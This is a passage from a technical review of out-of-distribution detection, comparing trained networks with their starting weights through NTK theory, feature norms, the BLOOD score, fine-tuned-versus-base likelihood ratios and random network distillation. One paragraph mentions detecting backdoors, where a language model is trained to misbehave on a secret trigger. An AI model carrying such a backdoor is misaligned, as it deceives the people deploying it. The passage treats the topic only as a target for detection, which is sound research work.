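Adding biases makes the proportionality inexact, but displacement still grows. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that the predictions of trained ReLU networks quickly become linear along directions leading away from the origin once they leave the region of the training data, and proves a version of this for infinitely wide networks. The untrained network is also linear far enough out, so the difference between the two is linear as well, and displacement grows without limit unless the slope of that difference is zero. Almost any input far enough from the data therefore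 looks familiar, which is nearly the same failure that Hein and colleagues proved for confidence. Extrapolation also depends on where the inputs lie relative to the origin, not only on their distance from the training data. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) finds that wide ReLU networks extrapolate quadratically near the origin, because moving all the inputs by the same amount changes the kernel.

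This matters less for images, because pixel values are bounded and rescaling every image to the same length removes the effect of overall brightness. Sensor readings and table columns may be unbounded, so an extreme value could produce a large displacement just because it is extreme. Training only the biases would also keep displacement bounded in Chaudhari and Moura's network, because the derivative with respect to a hidden unit's bias, unlike the derivative with respect to a weight, does not grow with the input. They did not test it on OOD detection.

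### When the kernel itself changes

Practical networks have finite width and learn features, which means that training changes what their hidden layers respond to. This also changes the kernel. In Chaudhari and Moura's network, the bound on the kernel's change is inversely proportional to the square root of the width, so quadrupling the number of hidden units halves the bound. That result covers networks with one hidden layer in which only the biases are trained. For a deep image classifier, a constant kernel is at best a rough approximation.

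Chen and colleagues give a reason to think it is a bad one. They prove that the error of a wide network with ordinary random initialisation cannot fall faster than $n^{-3/(d+3)}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ the dimension of the input. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If images filled all those dimensions, ten times as much data would lower this limit by only about 0.2%. Real classifiers improve much faster, and Chen and colleagues conclude that NTK theory may not fully explain their performance.

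The basic argument survives without a constant kernel. At any width, Huang and colleagues write the movement of an input's features as a sum over training examples and over time. Each term is the kernel at that moment, multiplied by a training signal that is the same for every input $x$. Familiar inputs still move further if their kernel values with the training data stay higher along the way. But now $K$ at initialisation is not enough to predict the result, because training decides which inputs become similar. (The loss matters as well. Under cross-entropy, the logits can grow indefinitely, so displacement depends partly on when training stops.)

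Feature learning could make displacement work better or worse. The last layer's contribution to the kernel is the inner product of the two inputs' features. If training makes frogs' features more alike and leaves the apple's different, the apple receives less of the correction meant for frogs. If the network learns a feature that the apple shares with frogs, such as "green and round", the apple receives more of that correction.

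In the extreme case, an unfamiliar input ends up with the same features as a familiar one. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls this feature collapse and reduces it by regularising the feature space during training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that detectors based on a classifier's features make errors that no choice of score can remove, because the features may not distinguish the two kinds of input. Displacement also uses the initial features. If an unfamiliar apple and a familiar frog finish at the same point, their displacements differ only if they started at different points, and even then the apple need not be the one that moved less. We need measurements, not just theory, to find out how often this happens in practice, including measurements of how far text moves inside fine-tuned language models.

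### Feature Space Singularity

Huang and colleagues built the best-developed detector based on this argument. It scores an input by how far the input's features lie from the common starting point $F^*$, which they call the Feature Space Singularity. They claim that the features of OOD inputs still concentrate near $F^*$ after training.

To test this explanation, the researchers tracked the features of a small network as it learned to classify handwritten digits, using photographs of clothing as the OOD inputs. The features of both kinds of image started in one cluster, and only those of the digits moved far from it during training. The researchers saw the same initial clustering in a 34-layer network for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and say it is common to most popular designs with random initialisation.

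The equations show that the network's output on an input changes slowly during training if the input's kernel values with the training data are small, but they don't show that these values are small for OOD inputs. For this weaker step of the explanation, the paper suggests only that the kernel "might" behave like the bell-shaped one in the first example, which falls with distance. The claim also covers only OOD inputs "with bounded norms", which excludes the extreme inputs on which a ReLU network's displacement grows without limit.

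The paper reports that its method outperforms maximum softmax probability on all six of its main benchmarks. The Mahalanobis distance is a stronger baseline. It measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, relative to the spread of the training features in each direction. The table gives AUROC for the four benchmarks that the previous section did not cover.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance | Distance from $F^*$ |
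|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 77.3% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Dogs from ImageNet | Other ImageNet photographs | 88.5% | 83.3% | 93.1% |
| Sharp photographs of faces | Blurry photographs of faces | 71.7% | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Bacterial genomes from before 2011 | Bacterial genomes from after 2016 | 69.6% | 70.4% | 74.8% |

The Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't use the initialisation, reached 99.1% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 82.5% on the web photographs of celebrities, only 0.4 and 4.2 points below the distance from $F^*$. So most of the large gain over softmax on those two benchmarks came from using features rather than from comparing with the initialisation. The evidence for $F^*$ comes from the dogs, the faces and the genomes, where it beats the Mahalanobis distance by four to ten points.

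Those margins depend on some tuning. Besides weighting the layers, the researchers changed each test image slightly to increase its distance from $F^*$, and again used examples of the OOD data to choose the size of the change. The Mahalanobis detector had the same advantages, so the comparison is fair.

The paper also tested covariate shift, using ImageNet photographs with 16 types of damage, such as added noise or compression, at five levels of severity. The AUROC for distance from $F^*$ was the highest on average and varied least between types of damage. Blurry faces were much harder to detect, perhaps because the labels for blur are unreliable or because natural blur is less obvious than artificial blur.

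No later work appears to have repeated these experiments or tested the score on newer networks. Researchers have instead studied a closely related quantity, the length of the feature vector.

### Do unfamiliar inputs have shorter feature vectors?

The feature norm is the distance from the origin to an input's features, so if $F^*$ lies near the origin, the norm and the distance from $F^*$ are nearly the same score. Several papers report that the norm is larger for familiar inputs. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) links this to late training, when the features of each class contract towards a single point and the class points spread out around their common average. This tends to put familiar inputs further from the origin. *DAVIS* (2026) finds that the mean, standard deviation and maximum of a network's activations are higher for ID images on most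 features.

The choice of layer makes a large difference. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and found that OOD images produced large norms in the last block of layers but small ones in the block before it. They attribute this to the last block's overconfidence. To choose a block without OOD data, they cut each training image into a three-by-three grid, shuffled the pieces, and picked the block whose norm fell most as a result. The layer for measuring displacement could be chosen the same way.

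With the chosen block, the norm had an AUROC of 98.7% on SVHN, compared with 94.1% for energy. On photographs of scenery, energy did better, with 90.3% against 84.6%. Yu and colleagues think the visual complexity of the images partly explains the difference. The house numbers in SVHN are simple and activate most of the network weakly, while busy pictures can activate the early layers more strongly than CIFAR-10 images do. To that extent, the norm depends on how much detail an image contains rather than on whether it resembles the training images.

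Evidence from larger networks goes against the general claim. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared the feature norms of ImageNet photographs with those of NINCO, a collection of natural photographs checked by its creators to exclude ImageNet's classes. The NINCO photographs often had larger norms, both in networks first trained on other data and in networks trained only on ImageNet. Random noise and other artificial images did tend to have small norms. Müller and Hein suggest that earlier findings of smaller norms for unfamiliar images came mostly from simple networks trained for unusually long.

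They also showed how the norm can cause detection errors. With the SwinV2-B network, a detector using the Mahalanobis distance classified any input with short features as familiar. When they halved the length of the OOD features without changing their direction, the detector accepted every OOD image, and when they doubled it, the detector accepted none. To remedy this, they rescale all feature vectors to length one, which discards the norm. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet photographs, rescaling cut the share of NINCO photographs wrongly accepted from 58.2% to 31.3%. Over 44 networks, the average fell from 53.8% to 42.9%.

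Discarding the norm slightly worsened results for two large networks trained with a particular recipe of data augmentation and regularisation, whose norms varied little to begin with. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) instead adjusts the lengths of feature vectors, using only ID data to choose the amount for each network. In most settings this works better than any fixed rule.

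An image's features can have a large norm even if training moved them only a little, because the norm measures distance from the origin and displacement measures distance from the starting point. Suppose a network has two features and every image starts at (2, 2). A familiar image ends at (3, 0), with a norm of 3.0 and a displacement of 2.2. An unfamiliar one ends at (2.4, 2.4), with a norm of 3.4 and a displacement of 0.6. Ranking by displacement correctly picks out the familiar image, whereas ranking by norm would pick the unfamiliar one. Müller and Hein did not compare the trained features with the initial ones, so their results leave open whether NINCO photographs move less than ImageNet photographs do.

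The results are more worrying for the distance from $F^*$. Huang and colleagues estimate $F^*$ from the trained features of random noise, and in most of the networks Müller and Hein examined, noise has short feature vectors. A feature vector's distance from $F^*$ differs from its norm by at most the length of $F^*$. In the last layer of such a network, the distance would therefore be close to the norm, and many NINCO photographs would probably score as more familiar than the ImageNet photographs the network was trained on.

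## Comparing a fine-tuned model with the pretrained model it started from

Displacement is easiest to measure in language models, because their starting weights are often public. A developer who wants a text classifier usually downloads a pretrained model, also called a base model, which has already learned from a large amount of general text, instead of starting from random weights. The developer then trains this model further on the task, which is called fine-tuning, and ends up with both the starting weights and the final ones.

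A pretrained model, unlike a random network, already represents patents and film reviews differently before fine-tuning begins, so an input's starting features carry information about it. In a classifier, only the small output layer added for the new task starts from random weights. Evidence from fine-tuning therefore applies to comparisons with an untrained network only by analogy, and the analogy may be loose. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, report that pretrained models detect OOD text best, while several kinds of text model without pretraining often do worse than chance.

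### The BLOOD score

The most direct evidence comes from Jelenić and colleagues, who investigated why their Jacobian-based detector, BLOOD (between-layer out-of-distribution detection), works. BLOOD applies to transformers, the network design behind most current language models. A transformer passes a text through a stack of layers, each turning one set of features, $h_l$, into the next, $h_{l+1}$. The researchers hypothesised that training makes these steps smooth for familiar texts, so that a small change in $h_l$ causes only a small change in $h_{l+1}$, and that the steps are less smooth for unfamiliar texts.

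If $J_l$ is the Jacobian of one step, the score for that step is the sum of its squared entries:

$$\phi_l(x) = \lVert J_l \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial h_{l+1,i}}{\partial h_{l,j}}\right)^2.$$

A high score means a sharp step. With 768 features per layer, $J_l$ has about 590,000 entries, and computing them all takes 768 passes through the step. BLOOD instead estimates $\phi_l$ by drawing two random vectors $v$ and $w$, whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance one, and computing $(w^{\top} J_l v)^2$, which takes one pass per draw. The expected value of this quantity is $\phi_l$, because the products of different entries of $J_l$ cancel out on average. Jelenić and colleagues used 50 draws.

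The squared entries of a Jacobian $J$ with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1) add up to 6. If every entry of $v$ and $w$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, then the absolute value of $w^{\top} J v$ is 4 a quarter of the time, 2 half the time and 0 a quarter of the time. The average of its square is therefore (16 + 4 + 4 + 0)/4, which is also 6.

Jelenić and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, on eight classification tasks each, with five runs per task. Both models have 12 layers and a little over 100 million weights. They used the One Billion Word Benchmark, a large and varied text collection, as OOD data. They computed BLOOD both as an average over all the steps and for the last step alone. The last step usually worked better, and the BLOOD figures below refer to it.

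### Which texts moved further

BLOOD uses only the fine-tuned weights. To find out where its signal comes from, Jelenić and colleagues measured how far each text's features moved during fine-tuning, as described earlier for RoBERTa and Amazon reviews. The table gives the probability, averaged over the layers, that a random ID text's features moved further than a random OOD text's. This equals the AUROC that the distance moved would have as a detection score.

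| Task | Classes | RoBERTa: ID text moved further | RoBERTa: BLOOD AUROC | ELECTRA: ID text moved further | ELECTRA: BLOOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 2 | 67% | 72.8% | 82% | 78.1% |
| Subjective or objective text | 2 | 79% | 74.7% | 77% | 77.4% |
| News topics | 4 | 73% | 62.0% | 81% | 80.3% |
| Types of question | 6 | 91% | 95.3% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Patent categories | 9 | 56% | 89.5% | 93% | 96.7% |
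| Amazon product categories | 12 | 53% | 93.2% | 82% | 91.7% |
| Film genres | 15 | 34% | 85.2% | 84% | 90.6% |
| Newsgroup topics (20 Newsgroups) | 20 | 41% | 72.0% | 79% | 82.5% |

For ELECTRA, the probability ranges from 77% to nearly 100%, as expected from the argument for displacement. For RoBERTa, it is 67% to 91% on the four simpler tasks but only 34% to 56% on the four harder ones. On film genres and newsgroups, the unfamiliar texts usually moved further. The RoBERTa results also varied a lot between runs. On patents, the standard deviation over five runs was 30 percentage points, so the result for any single fine-tuned model may be far from the average of 56%.

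Displacement in the last layer can be roughly compared with maximum softmax probability, although the displacement figures may include texts the models were trained on. Displacement had the higher AUROC on six of the eight tasks with ELECTRA, but the lower AUROC on all eight with RoBERTa. The two models are about the same size and were fine-tuned on the same tasks, but they were pretrained differently, so whether displacement works seems to depend heavily on the starting point. Neither result can therefore be assumed to hold for networks that start from random weights.

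Jelenić and colleagues think that hard tasks require larger changes during fine-tuning, and that these changes also affect unfamiliar texts, making their processing sharper. To test this, they reduced three of the hard tasks to two classes each. For RoBERTa, the probability that familiar texts moved further than unfamiliar ones rose from 56% to 95% on patents, from 53% to 92% on Amazon products and from 34% to 87% on film genres.

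This is good evidence that the task matters, not only the type of text. It does not show that difficulty is the cause, because removing most of the classes also removes most of the training texts. With the same number of passes through the data, the model is trained for fewer steps, so the way it processes unfamiliar texts has less chance to change.

BLOOD mostly got worse on the simplified tasks. On patents, its AUROC fell from 89.5% to 79.7% with RoBERTa and from 96.7% to 71.7% with ELECTRA, while that of maximum softmax probability rose from 70.2% to 89.7% with RoBERTa and from 78.6% to 93.2% with ELECTRA. Displacement works only if fine-tuning barely changes how the model processes unfamiliar texts, whereas BLOOD can benefit from a larger change if it makes that processing sharper. A high AUROC for BLOOD is therefore not evidence that displacement would work on the same model.

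### BLOOD against other detectors

Over the eight tasks with ELECTRA, BLOOD has an average AUROC of 87.0%, compared with 80.3% for maximum softmax probability and 82.0% for energy, and it beats energy on every task. With RoBERTa, the averages are 80.6% for BLOOD, 78.5% for maximum softmax probability and 83.4% for energy, and BLOOD beats energy on only three tasks. The Mahalanobis distance has higher averages than all of these, 90.0% for ELECTRA and 92.5% for RoBERTa, and beats BLOOD in fifteen of the sixteen combinations of model and task. However, it needs the training texts, which users of somebody else's model often don't have.

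All these tests used OOD text from an entirely different source. Jelenić and colleagues also tried two subtler shifts. For semantic shift, they trained the models on half of the newsgroup topics and used the other half as OOD data. With RoBERTa, BLOOD's AUROC was 61.6%, compared with 69.5% for maximum softmax probability. With ELECTRA, both were near 63%. For covariate shift, which the literature on text often calls background shift, they trained the models to classify the sentiment of film reviews and used Yelp reviews as OOD data. BLOOD reached 62.7% with RoBERTa and 59.4% with ELECTRA, compared with 54.3% and 43.0% for maximum softmax probability.

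An AUROC below 50% for the confidence score means that the classifier was usually more confident on the Yelp reviews than on the film reviews it had trained on. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that Yelp reviews are easier to classify because they are longer and contain more clues to their sentiment. BLOOD may have done better because it depends on how the network processes a text rather than on how clear the answer is. Still, its AUROC of about 60% is too low for most applications.

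The forum proposal changes an image slightly, measures how far the direction of its features moves, and treats high sensitivity as a sign of familiarity. One commenter doubted this premise because a network's features could well change quickly in some parts of the training distribution and slowly in others. The same doubt applies to BLOOD. A text may have a sharp step because it is unfamiliar or because texts of its kind already had one before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model's score alone is not enough to tell which. Subtracting the base model's score on the same text might help.

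### Subtracting the base model's likelihood

For models that generate text, the natural quantity to subtract is a log-probability. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on those before it. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole text. The comparison with the base model is the log-likelihood ratio,

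$$G(x) = \log p_{\text{finetuned}}(x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x),$$

or how much fine-tuning raised the log-probability of $x$. Familiar texts should gain more, so the novelty score is $-G(x)$. Unlike displacement, $G$ keeps its sign, so a text that became less likely counts as more novel than one that stayed the same.

A text can have a low likelihood under the fine-tuned model because it is unfamiliar, but also because it is long or contains rare words. Length and rare words lower the base model's likelihood too, so subtracting the base model's log-likelihood from the fine-tuned model's removes much of their effect. Suppose a model fine-tuned on legal documents and its base model give these values, in natural logarithms, for two sentences: "The lessee shall indemnify the lessor against all claims arising from the premises" and "The cat sat on the mat".

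| | Lease clause | Cat sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 16 | 7 |
| Log-likelihood, base model | −48 | −16 |
| Log-likelihood, fine-tuned model | −28 | −17 |
| Gain from fine-tuning, $G$ | +20 | −1 |

The cat sentence looks more familiar than the lease clause when judged by the fine-tuned likelihood alone (−17 against −28), because it is short and plain. The gain correctly ranks the lease clause as more familiar, since fine-tuning made that clause about 485 million times more probable and the cat sentence about a third as probable as before.

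There is also a general reason to expect larger gains on familiar texts. The average of $G$ over new texts from the training distribution is exactly how much fine-tuning reduced the model's loss on them, so it is positive whenever fine-tuning worked. Over texts drawn from the base model itself, the average can't be positive. A model's probabilities sum to one over all texts, so making some texts more likely makes others less likely, and taking logarithms can only lower the average. This argument does not cover OOD texts that resemble the training data. A court ruling may gain almost as much as a lease if both use the legal vocabulary that the model learned.

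Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, justify the ratio with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If the ID and OOD distributions are both known, the best possible test compares the ratio of a text's probabilities under the two with a threshold. The OOD distribution is unknown in practice, so they use the base model as a stand-in, assuming that an unfamiliar text will at least be ordinary human language. The ratio is the best test only to the extent that this assumption holds.

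### Experiments on the likelihood ratio

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 and Mistral, two families of openly available language models, and compared it with plain likelihood, without the subtraction. The table gives AUROC for the Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights.

| ID text | OOD text | Plain likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | Film review sentences (SST-2) | 0.8% | 100.0% |
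| 20 Newsgroups | Sentence pairs for testing logical inference (RTE) | 6.3% | 100.0% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Full film reviews (IMDB) | 75.5% | 100.0% |
| Requests to a digital assistant (ROSTD) | Requests of other kinds | 96.0% | 99.4% |
| Requests to a digital assistant (SNIPS) | Requests about weather and restaurant bookings | 91.2% | 99.3% |
| Requests of 150 kinds (CLINC150) | Requests of other kinds | 82.1% | 91.7% |
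| Ordinary text messages | Spam text messages | 96.0% | 86.6% |
| Ordinary emails (SpamAssassin) | Spam emails | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| Ordinary emails (Enron) | Spam emails | 72.1% | 99.1% |

An AUROC of 0.8% means that plain likelihood ranked nearly every pair of texts in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to text length. Newsgroup posts are much longer than the film review sentences, and each extra token lowers the likelihood.

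Differences in length, which the paper does not discuss, may also explain part of the ratio's perfect score against short sentences. $G$ is a sum over tokens, so if fine-tuning raises the log-probability of each familiar token by 0.3 on average, a post of 300 tokens gains 90 while a sentence of 20 gains 6. The ratio's perfect score against full film reviews is more convincing, because plain likelihood tended to rank those reviews as less likely than the newsgroup posts, which suggests that they are not much shorter.

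Plain likelihood did better on the text messages. Zhang and colleagues point out that spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters, so the base model also assigns spam a low likelihood. Subtracting its log-likelihood then removes some of the evidence that a message is spam. Message length may also matter. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested other detectors on a collection of spam text messages. When Saghir compared only messages of similar length, one detector's AUROC fell from 91.9% to 53.0%, although another's rose slightly. Saghir did not test likelihoods, so we don't know how much of the 96.0% comes from length.

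When examples of spam were available, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of the base model on them and used it in place of the base model. AUROC then rose to 99.8% or more on all three spam collections. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson argument, because the second model estimates the OOD distribution directly. However, this method no longer compares the fine-tuned model with its starting point, and it needs examples of the texts it should detect.

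The ratio is harder to apply to question-answering systems, because questions are short and carry little information. For a model fine-tuned on mathematics, the ratio computed on the question alone had an AUROC of just 21.4% at distinguishing mathematics problems from questions about encyclopedia passages. Zhang and colleagues let the fine-tuned model answer first and scored the answer, because the model should give sensible answers to familiar questions and strange ones to unfamiliar questions. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, for example, the mathematics model calculated the percentage of states that have them and answered "30".

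The answer can be scored on its own or given the question. For the mathematics model on the same two sets of questions, scoring the answer on its own gave an AUROC of 63.8%, and scoring it given the question gave 73.9%. But for a model fine-tuned on law, scoring the answer given the question gave only 39.2% on the encyclopedia questions and 0.5% on questions about everyday physical tasks, while scoring it on its own gave 90.8% and 99.2%. Zhang and colleagues recommend scoring the answer on its own because its AUROC was always above 50%, although not always the highest. With an unfamiliar model, a user would not know in advance which version ranks inputs backwards.

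An earlier study found the ratio weaker than a method based on contrastive learning, which trains a model to give related texts similar representations and other texts different ones. That study used GPT-2, a much smaller model, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its different result to model size. Their own results only partly support this explanation. Increasing the model from 7 to 13 billion weights changed AUROC by at most 0.2 percentage points on the three sets of assistant requests, and lowered the ratio's AUROC from 86.6% to 81.0% on spam text messages.

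### Later uses of the base model

No later study appears to have repeated these experiments directly, but several papers from 2025 and 2026 use related comparisons. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) uses a likelihood ratio to detect AI-written text. Detectors that use plain likelihood tend to flag formal human writing because, like AI-written text, it is predictable. Dividing by the likelihood under a model of human text removed this error. With GPT-2 fine-tuned on human writing as the reference, AUROC against New York Times text rose from 83.8% to 99.2%. However, the correction made the detector worse at recognising text from other AI models.

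*Watch the Weights* (2025) compares the two models' weights directly. If fine-tuning changes a layer's weight matrix from $W_0$ to $W_T$, then the layer's output on incoming features $h$ changes by $(W_T - W_0)h$. This is the displacement for a single layer with its input held fixed. A few directions often account for much of the difference between the matrices, and the paper finds that the main directions correspond to behaviours the model acquired in fine-tuning. Monitoring how strongly an input activates these directions can reveal such behaviours without any training data.

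One intended use is finding backdoors, where someone has trained a model to misbehave whenever a secret trigger appears. The trigger was in the fine-tuning data, but the person who deploys the model doesn't know about it. A large displacement is therefore a warning sign here, even though it would be reassuring if displacement were used as a novelty score.

### What an untrained language model would contribute

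The base model in the likelihood ratio cannot simply be swapped for a random one. An untrained language model has had no chance to learn which tokens are common or which follow each other. With small initial output weights, it gives every token nearly the same probability, $1/V$ for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. A text of $T$ tokens then has log-likelihood $-T\log V$, and the ratio becomes

$$\log p_{\text{trained}}(x) - \log p_{\text{untrained}}(x) \approx \log p_{\text{trained}}(x) + T\log V.$$

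The first term is plain likelihood and the second depends only on length. With 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, $\log V$ is about 10.4. In the earlier example, the lease clause would score −28 + 166 = 138 and the cat sentence −17 + 73 = 56. This ranking is right, but only because the lease clause is longer. A trained model gives an ordinary token a negative log-likelihood far below 10.4, so nearly every extra token raises the score, and a long unfamiliar text would score higher than a short familiar one. Plain likelihood has the opposite bias and favours short texts.

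Dividing by $T$ removes the length term and leaves only the average log-probability per token, so the untrained model does not affect the ranking. Some detectors use this average without a reference model. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) studies a detector that fine-tunes a language model on harmless activity logs from a simulated organisation and scores each employee's day by its average surprisal, the negative log-probability per token. This average does not correct for rare words or for activity that is generally hard to predict.

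In Zhang and colleagues' framework, using plain likelihood amounts to assuming that OOD texts are uniformly random strings. They argue that a base model is better because it has learned what human language looks like. They also tested an intermediate option from earlier work, which uses a small background model trained on random combinations of words. It reached 88.3% on CLINC150, between the 82.1% of plain likelihood and the 91.7% of the ratio, though the smaller model makes the comparison uneven. The success of the likelihood ratio therefore supports subtracting a *pretrained* model's output, but gives little evidence about subtracting a random one's. This argument applies only to the output probabilities, because an untrained network's inner features do vary with the input.

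### Detection with frozen pretrained features

The base model may be informative enough to detect OOD texts without fine-tuning. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) tested this in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*. They took features from RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning, and scored each text by its Mahalanobis distance from the ID training texts or by its distance to a nearby training text.

When the unfamiliar texts came from a different dataset, the frozen model nearly always detected them better than the fine-tuned versions did. With 20 Newsgroups as ID data and RTE inference sentences as OOD data, the frozen model accepted none of the OOD texts at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID texts, while the best fine-tuned version accepted 24.8%. For full film reviews against film review sentences, a covariate shift, the frozen model had an AUROC of 99.6% with the Mahalanobis distance, compared with 89.3% for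 the best fine-tuned version. On 20 Newsgroups, the frozen model's AUROC was 99% or higher against every OOD dataset. Its scores were within one point of the likelihood ratio's on the three datasets that both studies used, although RoBERTa is more than fifty times smaller than the smallest Llama 2 model.

Uppaal and colleagues explain this by how the texts cluster. The pretrained model places all the newsgroup posts in one cluster and the texts of other datasets in separate ones. Fine-tuning splits the newsgroup cluster into topics and moves them apart, and unfamiliar texts then fall between them. Detection worsened as fine-tuning continued. With one fine-tuning method, AUROC on RTE fell from 95.5% after the first pass through the data to 91.9% after the tenth.

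When the unfamiliar texts were new classes from the same source, however, the fine-tuned model did better than the frozen one. Uppaal and colleagues split a collection of news headlines into familiar and unfamiliar categories. AUROC with the Mahalanobis distance was 55.0% for the frozen model and 87.7% after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the two sets of headlines overlapped almost completely, and learning to tell the familiar categories apart also separated them from the unfamiliar ones. The base model's features thus detect a change of source, while fine-tuning helps to detect a change of class.

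Measuring displacement by subtracting the starting features from the fine-tuned ones can discard useful information. Fine-tuning can move the features of two texts from different sources equally far, even when the pretrained features made the texts easy to tell apart. A developer who has both models could use the pretrained model to check a text's source and the fine-tuned one to classify it. Freezing RoBERTa and training only a new output layer is a poor substitute for full fine-tuning. In Uppaal and colleagues' test, it classified 61% of newsgroup posts correctly after 100 passes through the data, compared with 86% after ten passes of full fine-tuning.

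Newer pretrained models have narrowed the gap on new classes. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, measured the Mahalanobis distance from the average of all ID texts, without using class labels. On CLINC150, AUROC was 79.1% with frozen BERT, a model from 2018, and rose from 85.6% with the smallest of three frozen Qwen3 models to 90.3% with the largest. The best fine-tuned version of BERT reached 82.1%. On another benchmark, with film reviews as ID data and texts from other sources as OOD data, fine-tuned BERT was still ahead, with 98.1% against 95.1% for the largest Qwen3 model. These comparisons change both the model and the fine-tuning, so they show that a new frozen model can match an old fine-tuned one, but they don't show whether fine-tuning Qwen3 would help. *Reliable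 and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which fine-tuning Llama models on ID data improved detection.

Barkley and colleagues saw a similar pattern in images. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, AUROC rose from 86.4% for the smallest of three frozen image models to 97.0% for the largest.

Detection with frozen features can still fail badly when the unfamiliar texts are of the same general kind as the familiar ones. Saghir summarised how each text's features change from layer to layer in a frozen Qwen3 model and measured how far each summary was from those of ordinary texts. For hate speech, with texts matched for length, AUROC was 44.4%, which means that a hateful text usually scored as closer to the ordinary texts than another ordinary text did. A simple classifier trained on the summaries with labelled examples of both kinds reached 64.4%,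 so the summaries did contain relevant information.

Saghir attributes the reversal to differences in spread. A group's average squared distance from a reference point is the squared distance of its centre from that point plus its spread around the centre. If ordinary texts are centred on the reference point with a spread of 9, their average squared distance is 9. If hateful texts have a centre at a squared distance of 1 and a spread of 6, their average is 7, so they are closer to the reference point on average even though their centre is farther away. This difference in spread can't be learned by fitting a detector only to ID texts.

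## Random network distillation: novelty as failure to predict an untrained network

Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to predict the outputs of another, untrained network. Unlike detection with frozen features, it doesn't rely on what a pretrained model has learned. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced RND for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards.

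In some video games, an agent that presses buttons at random may never find a reward. A common remedy is an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In a game with few possible screens, the bonus could be $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has seen the screen. But in most games the agent sees any exact screen at most once, so it has to judge how similar a new screen is to earlier ones. This is much the same problem as OOD detection, with the earlier screens as the training data.

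### The algorithm

RND computes the distillation error $E(x)$ as follows:

1. Draw separate random weights for the target $g$ and the predictor $u$, and freeze the target.
2. Rescale the inputs by subtracting the mean of each pixel and dividing by its standard deviation, then clip the results to between −5 and 5.
3. Train the predictor by gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between $u(x)$ and $g(x)$ on the inputs seen so far.
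4. Score a new input by the same squared difference.

In a game, the agent repeatedly collects screens, receives the predictor's error on each one as a bonus, and trains the predictor on them, so the bonus shrinks as the screens become familiar. An OOD detector instead trains the predictor once on a fixed dataset and then freezes both networks.

Burda and colleagues call rescaling the inputs crucial, because a frozen target can't adapt to their scale. Without it, the target's outputs may hardly vary from one input to the next. A predictor could then match them almost everywhere by giving nearly the same output for every input, so its error would be small on unfamiliar inputs too.

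### Why the target is a random network

Earlier exploration methods often trained a network to predict the next screen and used its error as the bonus. This fails when the next screen depends on chance. If a game shows a coin toss, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25 on every toss, no matter how many the agent has watched. An agent rewarded for this error can get stuck in front of a television showing static, so researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

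Burda and colleagues give four reasons why a prediction error can be large. The predictor may have been trained on too few similar inputs, the target output may be random, the predictor may lack the information or capacity to represent that output, or training may fail to find the best predictor. Only the first indicates novelty. A fixed random target network rules out the second and third, because its output depends only on the input and a predictor of the same design can represent it. In the coin example, the target network has one output for the picture of heads and another for tails. The predictor receives the picture as input, so it can learn both outputs, and its error falls to zero.

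To test this, Burda and colleagues changed only the prediction problem. The comparison agent had to predict the target's features for the next screen from the current screen and the chosen action. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game randomly repeated some of the agent's actions, so the agent could never predict which side of the doorway it would be on. It scored an average of 400, compared with 8,152 for RND.

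A random target only partly solves the problem, because each picture of static is new and the error stays high until the predictor has learned how the target responds to static in general. *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the error persists wherever the target varies in a way that is hard for the predictor to learn, whether or not the variation matters.

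### The tests on digits and games

Burda and colleagues first tried the method on the MNIST handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, varying the proportions but not the total number of images, and measured its error on new images of the other digit. The error fell as they included more examples of that digit in the training data, which is how a novelty score should behave. They did not report an AUROC or compare RND with another detector.

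The main result was on Montezuma's Revenge, a game notorious for its rare rewards. RND scored 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus, 3,700 for the best earlier method and 4,753 for an average human player. Agents trained on the bonus alone still found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. But RND found no positive rewards on Pitfall!, and it did slightly worse on Solaris than the algorithm without a bonus.

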